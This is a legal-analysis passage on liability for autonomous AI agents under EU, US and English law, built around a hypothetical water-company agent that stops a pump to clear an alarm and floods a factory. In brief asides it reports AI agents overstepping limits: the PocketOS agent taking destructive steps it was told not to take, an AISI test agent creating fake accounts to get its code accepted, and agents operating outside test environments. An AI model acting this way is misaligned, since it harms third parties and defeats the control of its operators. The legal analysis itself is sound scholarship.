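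A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its own materials. General-purpose agents are hard to classify because their vendors advertise them for almost any task and seldom mention specific uses such as controlling pumps.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider expressly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a vendor couldn't rely on terms that ban infrastructure use if its user manual explained how to connect the agent to a control room.

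If the vendor excludes such uses properly, the agent falls outside the high-risk rules, and a customer who uses it to answer email has no duties under Article 26. A customer who connects it to safety-critical pumps anyway takes on a provider's duties, which go far beyond a deployer's. Article 25(1) treats a firm as the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The water company, which has never seen inside the model, would then have to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation, have its conformity assessed, and satisfy Articles 12 and 14.

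Since the amendments, the original vendor has to help a firm in this position by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exclusion keeps the vendor out of the high-risk category, but it can leave the water company with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information needed to perform them. A careful firm would take that as a reason to choose a different agent. If the company ignored the exclusion, that would be good evidence in a damages claim that it chose the wrong tool for the task.

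### Are the deployer's duties really light?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is too easy on deployers, the companies closest to what an agent does. They read it as requiring providers to design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They describe the monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspension when a risk appears.

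The text of Article 26 doesn't support letting a deployer ignore the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. If a deployer could do so, the water company could read the vendor's instruction to approve every pump command, appoint a qualified supervisor and still let the agent run without approval. Paragraph 1 requires measures to ensure that deployers follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom is about how to implement the measures, and it would be odd to grant it to firms that need not implement them at all.

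Article 26 sets no staffing levels, response times or minimum number of checks. It requires deployers to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if a vendor's instructions suggest checking the logs monthly, a monthly check may be enough under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the instructions elsewhere in the article, and it is a stronger criticism than the claim that deployers can ignore the instructions.

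The vendor writes the instructions, so it can also demand too much, including reviews that no human could perform. Article 14 offers some protection because it requires the vendor to design a system that people can oversee effectively, but a regulator or court would have to be willing to examine whether people can do what the instructions require.

### NIS2: access control and the people at the top

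The EU's NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) covers many of the companies likely to connect an AI agent to important systems, although it doesn't mention agents. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. As a directive, it takes effect through each member state's own legislation, which was due by October 2024, but several states missed that deadline.

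Article 21 requires these organisations to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to their network and information systems. The measures must include access control policies, incident handling and supply chain security. An incident is any event that compromises the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so an agent's mistake can qualify even if no hacker is involved. The organisation must give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

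A more detailed regulation from 2024 requires cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital companies to assign access rights according to least privilege, which elsewhere is only good security advice. They must also address access by systems as well as by people. A European water company has the more general duty in Article 21, but it would find it hard to argue that an all-purpose administrator credential is appropriate access control.

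Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve the security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must also make it possible to hold the managers liable for breaches. Under Germany's implementing law, which took effect in December 2025, managers are liable to their own organisation, much as Delaware directors are. The German duty is easier to breach, however, because a claimant doesn't have to show bad faith.

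### A rule for the American power grid

The United States has no general equivalent of NIS2, but it has binding security standards for the high-voltage power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and a federal commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

One of these standards, CIP-004, requires grid companies to authorise electronic access to their more important control systems based on need. At least once every 15 months, they must check that each account's privileges are correct and necessary. An agent generally acts through an account, so a grid company that gave its agent an administrator account for convenience would have trouble passing this check.

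CIP-004 was written with employees in mind. It also calls for background checks and security training, which make sense for the engineer who supervises an agent but not for the agent. The 15 months allowed between access reviews is a long interval for software whose permissions and behaviour can change in a week. A company could meet the review requirement and still leave an agent with excessive privileges for over a year.

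CIP-004 would not apply to an American water company. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires most larger water systems to assess risks to their automated equipment, but it doesn't specify what access an operator may grant.

### The Market Access Rule

The most developed precedent for supervising autonomous software comes from the stock market. Around 2010, brokers were letting some customers' trading programs send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without passing through the brokers' own checks, a practice known as naked access. A faulty program could place thousands of orders before anyone noticed, and the broker would have to pay for them.

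In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which ended the practice. A broker with access to an exchange, whether it uses that access itself or provides it to customers, must have controls that:

- block orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition
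- limit the trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has approved
- send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff who watch for problems.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for sharing some tasks with another broker. The broker can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's program has its own limits. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

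*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from "action control", which governs what it may do at the moment it acts. The Market Access Rule requires both. An approved trading program has permission to trade, but the broker must still check each order before it reaches the market. The water company's equivalent would be a separate program, controlled by the company rather than the agent's vendor, that checks every pump command and blocks any that would stop more than one pump at a time.

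The rule was easier to write for trading than it would be for agents in general. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can set numerical limits. Payments, deletions and the number of emails an agent sends are just as easy to limit, but a limit that catches a misleading email or a subtly wrong change to a program is much harder to write. Brokers also need a licence and have a specialised regulator, unlike most firms that connect agents.

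### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in 2012

The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, describes what happened when the firm lacked such controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Before trading began on 1 August 2012, a Knight technician installed new software on the servers that sent out customers' orders, but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once activated a trading function the firm stopped using in 2003. When orders reached the missed server, the setting activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled.

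The system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could block orders. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on staff watching a screen and produced no automatic alerts. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those too.

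The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement case under the rule. It did not have to prove that the technician had been careless, because the missing controls were themselves the breach, and this made the case much easier to prove than an ordinary negligence claim.

The penalty was about 2.6% of the loss. The loss itself was the main punishment, since Knight bore most of it and needed a $400 million rescue within days. The damage an AI agent causes often falls on someone else. A firm that doesn't expect to bear the loss has less reason to build controls, so a rule for agents would need larger penalties or a reliable way for victims to claim compensation.

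### How a breach helps an American claimant

A breach of a statute or regulation can help a plaintiff prove negligence. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, many American courts use the statute as the standard of care, so the jury doesn't have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. Courts in other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a statute or regulation, the breach caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the rule was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

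Many claims fail because the law was not meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. In the English case of *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. The pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner lost the case because Parliament had required pens to stop disease spreading between animals, not to keep animals on deck. A factory that lost power because a grid company's AI agent had excessive privileges would have a similar problem. The grid company would argue that the NERC standards exist to keep the grid as a whole reliable, not to protect individual customers.

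The breach must also have caused the damage. If the water company had deleted its logs after five months when the law required six, that breach could not have caused the flood. The same goes for a late incident report, unless an earlier one would have prevented further damage. Breaches of the rules on access, competent oversight and suspension are much more useful to a claimant.

### Protective statutes in Europe

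The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages, so European claimants depend on national law. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, someone who culpably breaches a statute intended to protect others must compensate them. Dutch law likewise denies compensation if the rule was not meant to protect against the damage the claimant suffered. French courts are generally more generous and tend to treat the breach of a legal duty as fault without asking whom the rule protects.

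No European court has decided whether Article 26 is a protective statute, but the diesel emissions litigation suggests how one might approach the question. German courts had held for years that EU rules on approving vehicles did not protect individual buyers against financial loss. In March 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, that the rules did protect buyers, and Germany's highest civil court allowed damages that June.

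A claimant would point out that the AI Act aims to protect health and safety, and that its definition of a safety component refers to property. The defendant would answer that the Act mainly regulates how products reach the market and leaves enforcement to public authorities. The outcome may differ from one duty to the next, because a duty to suspend a dangerous system seems designed to protect anyone in danger, while the duty to keep logs mostly helps people investigate afterwards.

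The factory owner may not need the answer, because section 823(1) of the German Civil Code already covers careless damage to property. The question matters more to people with purely financial losses, such as a business that has to close for a week when an agent cuts off its water. They usually can't recover those losses under section 823(1), but a protective statute can entitle them to compensation.

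The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made these claims easier to prove by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving proof of causation to national rules of evidence.

### Why compliance is not always a defence

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that obeyed every applicable rule can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Legislators usually set minimum standards, and they can't anticipate every danger.

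If the vendor's instructions required a weekly review of the logs and the water company did every review, it may have satisfied the monitoring duty in Article 26. But a court could still find it careless to give an alarm-clearing agent control of the pumps, because the company's engineers knew what would happen if a pump stopped, and whoever wrote the instructions may not have known. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, so a company can't argue that the Act replaced them.

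Compliance still counts as evidence of care, and it is most persuasive when the regulator considered the risk that caused the accident. Sometimes it can defeat a claim entirely. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. No federal rule on AI agents deliberately gives firms a comparable choice, so an American firm is unlikely to succeed with this defence today.

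A legislature can also reward compliance directly. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The defence covers unauthorised access to personal information, so it might help a company whose AI agent let a stranger into its customer records, but it would not help against a claim for physical damage, such as a flooded factory.

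## Liability without proof of carelessness

Suppose the water company had taken every precaution the factory owner's lawyers could name, and the agent still stopped the pump. A negligence claim would probably fail, and the factory owner would bear the $10 million loss. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that whoever suffers a loss bears it unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else. Several rules can shift a loss without proof that the company was careless, but most of them fit AI agents badly.

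### Liability for employees and for software

If the shift supervisor carelessly ignored an alert, the water company is vicariously liable, however carefully it hired and trained the supervisor.

A claimant doesn't always have to identify which employee was careless. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient went into an English hospital with two stiff fingers and came out with four stiff fingers. He couldn't say which member of staff was at fault, but the Court of Appeal held the hospital liable because its staff had provided all the treatment and it couldn't show that they had taken proper care. A court could likewise infer carelessness if a water company's engineers, IT staff and night shift had all handled the agent. But that inference still depends on someone having been careless, which may not be the case.

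The factory owner might then argue that the company is vicariously liable for the agent itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) makes this hard to argue. A comment on its definitions describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treats a malfunction like that of any other tool, even if nobody anticipated it. On this view, the agent is legally closer to a tool than to an employee. An employer is also vicariously liable only if an employee commits a wrong, and software can't commit one if it owes no duties. Herbosch considers the discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents misplaced.

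This gives companies an incentive to replace people with agents even when the agents are no safer. Suppose a human operator and a carefully restricted agent each have a 1% chance a year of flooding the factory, and that the human would do so only through negligence. The company's expected liability is $100,000 a year if it employs the human and zero if it uses the agent, provided the company itself took reasonable care.

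### Judging the agent by objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way to remove that incentive. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they accept that AI programs have no intentions and argue that the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards. They say a company should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

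Under this proposal, a jury would ask whether a reasonable operator would have switched off a working pump to clear an alarm. If not, the company would pay, regardless of which credential it had issued the agent. This resembles vicarious liability but does not require a human wrongdoer.

One objection to judging agents by a human standard is that agents and people make different mistakes. Even if an agent caused half as many floods as a human, its owner would still have to pay for each flood that a reasonable human would have avoided. But employers are already liable for a driver's careless turn, even if the driver has been careful for twenty years. Herbosch is concerned instead that the human standard may become too low. Developers should have a reason to keep improving an agent even if it outperforms people, so Herbosch would also compare its results with what AI can reasonably achieve.

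*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a client note from the law firm Jones Walker (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), describes Daniel Gervais and John Nay's "phantom agent" paper, published by Stanford's CodeX centre in 2026. The paper is mainly about wrongs that require intent. Gervais and Nay separate *status* (whether something is a legal person) from *attribution* (how the law assigns intent and responsibility). Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, so they could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and assign responsibility for it to a person or company.

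Gervais and Nay would decide when to do so by considering how far the agent departed from its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was working. The agent in AISI's test, which created fake accounts to get its code accepted, would easily meet the first two criteria. The difficulty of explaining an agent's behaviour seems out of place on the list, because it is weak evidence that anyone intended what happened, though it may justify making the defendant explain it. Lee and colleagues stress that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test. The factors would help a victim of fraud more than the factory owner, who doesn't need to prove intent.

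English law has a narrower rule that could produce a result like Ayres and Balkin's. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority could be liable for the negligence of an outside contractor's swimming staff, because the authority had to ensure that someone took care of the pupil. If an AI agent took over part of that work, a court could ask whether the pupil received proper care without deciding who failed to provide it. But the rule mostly protects people in a defendant's care, such as pupils and patients, so it would not normally help a neighbouring factory.

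### California Civil Code section 1714.46

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it took effect in January 2026.

Those verbs cover the model developer, the vendor, the connecting firm and the operator. But the section only removes a defence. It creates no new claim and, as Lee and colleagues explain, does not impose strict liability. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others). The factory owner still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised claim. The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents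 and Hugging Face will test how much the section adds.

Under section 1714.46, the water company can't argue that it isn't liable because the agent stopped the pump on its own. It can still argue that it had no reason to expect an agent that clears alarms to touch a pump. Judges will have to separate these similar-sounding arguments. The first treats the agent's independence as an excuse in itself, while the second concerns what the company could have known. The second argument is still risky, because an expert who testifies that agents are unpredictable also gives the jury a reason to think the company should have restricted this one.

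The section may change few results, since courts were already unlikely to accept the excuse. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. But it still based liability on carelessness, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

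### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the same excuse in September remarks quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). He objected to the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" and said that in many supposed escapes the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

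Comparing an agent to a tool works well when an operator orders it to break into a server, but is less helpful when nobody gave the order. PocketOS had told its agent not to take destructive steps, and AISI had asked its agents to attack a simulated network. Calling the agent a tool means that a person or company must answer for the damage, but it doesn't settle which one, or whether that party is liable only if it was careless.

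Ferguson's earlier record suggests he doesn't favour automatic liability for AI companies. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson thought the supplier of a tool with lawful uses should be liable for a customer's wrongdoing only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

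The FTC can act without proving negligence. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in September that the agency was investigating several AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

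Private claimants can't sue under section 5, so they couldn't use it to recover the cost of the factory. In April, Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson had also told lawmakers the agency shouldn't become a general AI regulator.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that American courts impose strict liability on whoever carries them out. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. California courts use an older list of six factors, which also includes whether the activity suits its location and how valuable it is to the community. The judge decides whether the activity qualifies.

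Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. A remaining risk isn't enough for this doctrine to apply, since even careful driving leaves some risk. In the earlier example, the restricted credential cut the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.2%, and a defendant would cite that reduction to show that ordinary precautions work.

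*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) supports the defendant. A railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a Chicago suburb, and the railway that had to pay for the clean-up sued the company that had shipped the chemical. The federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability. It reasoned that careful maintenance and handling could prevent such leaks, so negligence law was adequate. The factory owner would have to show that agents, unlike tank cars, can act dangerously even when everybody has done their job properly.

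The outcome also depends heavily on how the judge describes the activity. "Using business software" is common and mostly harmless. "Letting an unpredictable system control flood equipment without supervision" sounds much more dangerous, but it also sounds careless, which makes the claim one of negligence again. The doctrine would suit an activity that remains very dangerous even with good restrictions, perhaps a test of an agent's ability to attack industrial controls with its safeguards off. It covers only physical harm, so it doesn't suit a claim over a lost database.

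### *Rylands v Fletcher*

The English rule of strict liability for dangerous things comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner in Lancashire had contractors build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath it and didn't seal them properly, and the water burst through into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless. It approved the rule that anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. The rule applies only if the use of the land is "non-natural", which courts now interpret as extraordinary and unusual.

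The later case of *Transco v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003) would be an obstacle for the factory owner, even though the rule looks ideal for them. Water from a leaking pipe that supplied a council tower block washed away an embankment supporting a gas main. The House of Lords rejected the gas company's claim because supplying water to a block of flats was an ordinary use of land.

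The agent makes little difference to a *Rylands* claim, because the dangerous thing that escaped was the water. The company's liability would be the same if a rusty switch had stopped the pump. The rule protects interests in land, so courts would have to extend it considerably to cover an agent that "escapes" onto the internet.

In England, section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991 makes water companies strictly liable for loss caused by water escaping from their pipes, "however caused", with a few exceptions. If the flood came from a burst main, the factory owner might win without raising the company's use of AI.

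### Product liability in the United States

A factory owner could also sue the agent's vendor. Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California has held manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and other states have similar rules. These claims apply to businesses that sell or distribute products. The water company only used the agent, so it would not ordinarily be a defendant in such a case.

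American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the maker is liable even if it took every possible care. A design is usually defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and this comparison of risks and benefits resembles the Hand formula. California law is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

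An agent's harmful output usually comes from its training, which courts are likely to regard as design. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. This works best if the data differed from the developer's own specification, for instance because a batch of mislabelled examples was included by mistake. It works less well if the developer used the data it meant to use, because every copy of the model would then match its intended design and the complaint would be about the design itself.

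A vendor may also argue that software is not a product, or that an agent it runs on its own servers is a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed several claims over a chatbot's design to go forward after a 14-year-old's death. Lee and colleagues note that the court ruled at an early stage and did not decide whether those claims were right.

Product liability covers damage to a business's property, so the factory's claim isn't barred because it is a business. Purely financial losses generally aren't covered. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court held that commercial buyers couldn't recover in tort for turbines that had damaged only themselves. Most states have a similar rule, so a business customer whose product simply fails has to rely on its contract. A company like PocketOS would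 therefore have to persuade a court that its lost data was property separate from the product. If the court saw only a failed product and lost income, the claim would probably fail.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether the customer installs the software or uses it online. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. An agent sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear. The new directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone developed or supplied it as part of a commercial activity.

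A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products connected to it. A vendor that retains control over its agent through updates can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale.

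The directive is much less useful to businesses because only human beings can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage. If the agent's flood had spread beyond the factory, individuals who suffered damage might have had a claim under the directive, but businesses would not.

| Victim of the flood | Claim under the directive, if the agent was defective |
|---|---|
| Company that owns the factory | None, because only human beings can claim |
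| Night worker who is injured | Yes |
| Resident whose furniture is ruined | Yes |
| Carpenter whose workshop tools are ruined | None, because the tools are used exclusively for work |
| Carpenter whose van also carries the family | Yes, for the van |
| Resident whose family photos are lost from a flooded computer | Yes, because the data are not used for work |
| Shopkeeper who closes for a week | None for the lost income alone |

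EU lawmakers designed the directive mainly to protect consumers, and businesses can insure their property and bargain over contracts. That reasoning is persuasive for PocketOS, which chose its suppliers, but less so for the factory, which had no contract with anyone in the agent's supply chain. The factory owner would have to rely on national rules such as section 823 of the German Civil Code.

### When the connecting firm becomes a manufacturer

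The directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else make it and markets it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. The agent's vendor qualifies. The model developer can be liable as a component manufacturer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A water company that built its own agent from a developer's model would also be a manufacturer, even if it never sold the agent.

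A company that buys a finished agent can become its manufacturer by substantially modifying it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. EU or national safety rules sometimes specify what counts as substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

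The water company probably wouldn't become a manufacturer by entering an administrator credential on the settings page, because the vendor expected customers to connect the agent to their systems. That would be careless use of the product rather than a modification of it. The company would be much more likely to count as a manufacturer if it wrote a new tool that let an IT-ticket agent operate pumps, because this would give the agent a new purpose and a new way to cause harm. A firm that becomes a manufacturer this way can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product it didn't affect.

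The test therefore gives little weight to how much access a firm gives an agent, which was the choice that mattered most in the PocketOS case. A firm that gives an unmodified agent far too much access can still count as only a user, liable only if someone proves it was careless or some other rule applies.

### Whether liability should depend on fault

In the basic economic model, a company takes the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence law, although many people assume that strict liability makes companies take more. The water company would buy the restricted credential under negligence law to avoid being found careless, and under strict liability to avoid paying for floods.

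The difference is who bears the remaining risk. The restricted credential costs $40,000 a year and leaves an expected flood loss of $20,000. This example assumes that the agent saves the company $50,000 a year in wages, and it leaves out any floods that human staff would cause.

| Yearly amounts | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Wages the agent saves | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the restricted credential | $40,000 | $40,000 |
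| Expected compensation the company pays | $0 | $20,000 |
| Company's result | $10,000 gain | $10,000 loss |
| Factory's expected loss without compensation | $20,000 | $0 |

Under negligence law, the company uses the agent and gains $10,000, while the factory loses $20,000. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that loss, which is more than it gains, so it doesn't use the agent. A jury applying negligence law could in theory reach the same result by finding that using the agent at all was careless, but the jury would need all these figures.

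The best economic argument for strict liability here is that it doesn't require courts to estimate how often agents fail, which they can't yet do. The company that decides how widely to use its agents has the best information about them and also pays for its mistakes. Strict liability also compensates the factory owner, who could do little to prevent the flood, although it can't help if the defendant is insolvent.

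Opponents of liability without proof of carelessness worry about moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else pays. For example, a factory might leave expensive machines on a floor that often floods if someone else would pay for the damage. Courts can reduce this problem by awarding careless victims less compensation. The risk is greater with customers, who could connect an agent to everything they own if they knew the developer would pay for any accident.

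A more serious objection is that liability could be open-ended. A flaw in a widely used model could cause accidents at thousands of companies in the same week, and a developer liable for every lost hour of business might withdraw useful products or fail to find insurance. Legislatures can limit the damages. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's injury up to a fixed sum, and escapes liability for the rest if it proves it wasn't negligent. A similar rule for physical damage by agents would guarantee some compensation without making the developer or connecting firm insure every business that depends on it.

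Herbosch adds that agents may have benefits their owners can't charge for, such as lessons from one accident that make later versions safer. If the water company's agent produced $30,000 a year in such benefits, using it would be worthwhile overall, but strict liability would still discourage the company from doing so. Herbosch suggests covering part of the harm through insurance schemes or public subsidies. The argument has merit for medical research but is weaker for a company that only wants to save on night staff. A factory owner might fairly object to paying for lessons that benefit everyone else.

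### Those who chose the agent and those who didn't

Herbosch's answer to the dispute depends on whether the injured person chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can compare products, check the output and decide how far to trust it. Making the developer pay for every mistake would give the client less reason to be careful. If an agent is too complex for customers to judge, Herbosch would still hold its developer liable, but would reduce the compensation according to the customer's own responsibility.

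A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car made no such choice. Leaving the cyclist with the loss achieves nothing, because a person who doesn't know about the system can't take precautions against it. Herbosch would therefore let outsiders claim against both the developer and the company or person using the agent.

The article is less clear about whether the user's liability should be strict. It first describes strict liability as necessary to give both developers and users the right incentives, then rejects it for users because it "lacks the necessary flexibility". It concludes that the user's duty should rise with what the user knows, until in simple cases the duty closely resembles strict liability.

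That position would be demanding for the water company, whose engineers know exactly what happens when a pump stops. The factory owner is an outsider like the cyclist. PocketOS chose its agent, so it would have to accept much of its own loss. Its car rental customers are harder to classify. They chose PocketOS but probably didn't know that a coding agent could reach their bookings, so they resemble outsiders except that they have a contract.

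### Proposals to make developers liable

Two proposals in Congress, neither of them law, would give third parties a stronger claim against AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 2026).

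In Europe, incidents involving agents have revived calls for a law to replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal.

A rule for "unintended actions" would cover the cases that Ferguson's hammer leaves out, but it would have to specify whose intention matters. Neither the developer nor the supervisor intended the model to stop the pump. If the developer's lack of intent were enough to make it liable, it could owe the factory owner $10 million because a customer it had never dealt with handed over an administrator credential. Developers might respond by restricting what their models can do, which would make agents safer, or by refusing to serve water companies. A fair version would let the developer recover from a connecting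 firm that granted excessive privileges, so that the firm still had a reason to restrict them.

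## Unexpected behaviour: foreseeability, causation and proof

The water company will probably say that nobody could have expected the agent to stop a pump. It connected the agent so that it could clear alarms, and neither the company's engineers nor the vendor had seen it stop a pump before. California's section 1714.46 does not bar this defence, and whether it succeeds depends on how precisely the company had to foresee the harm.

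### Risk, type and manner of harm

IMDA's working group distinguished the risk of harm, the type of harm and how the harm happens. A company owes a duty of care only if it should have foreseen a risk of harm to someone in the claimant's position. It is liable only for types of harm that it should have foreseen, such as physical injury or financial loss. It generally does not need to have foreseen the particular sequence of events that led to the harm.

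The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal that Singapore courts follow. Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were playing there, a lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and one boy was severely burned. The House of Lords held that the Post Office was liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because it was foreseeable that a child could burn himself on a lamp.

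*The Wagon Mound* (1961) reached the opposite result. Oil from a ship spread across Sydney harbour, caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council accepted that the defendants could not reasonably have known that oil on water would burn. The defendants were therefore not liable for the fire, although they should have expected the oil to foul the wharf. Fire and fouling both damage property, so the type of harm that must be foreseeable can be narrower than "property damage", and lawyers will argue over how broadly to describe it.

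Courts ignore the manner of harm because accidents are nearly always odd in their details. If claimants had to show that the defendant could have predicted the sequence of events, victims of the strangest accidents would go uncompensated even when an ordinary precaution would have prevented the harm. The water company's engineers knew that a stopped pump could flood the neighbours, and they did not have to foresee that software would stop a pump to silence its alarm.

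The distinction is harder to apply to other agents. The Singapore group imagined a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. On one view, the company is liable because it should have foreseen financial losses, if only from bad trades. But bad trades mostly hurt the company and its clients, so the company could fairly reply that it had no reason to foresee harm to the strangers its agent stole from. The group conceded that the line between type and method can be fine.

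### Do published incidents make overreach foreseeable?

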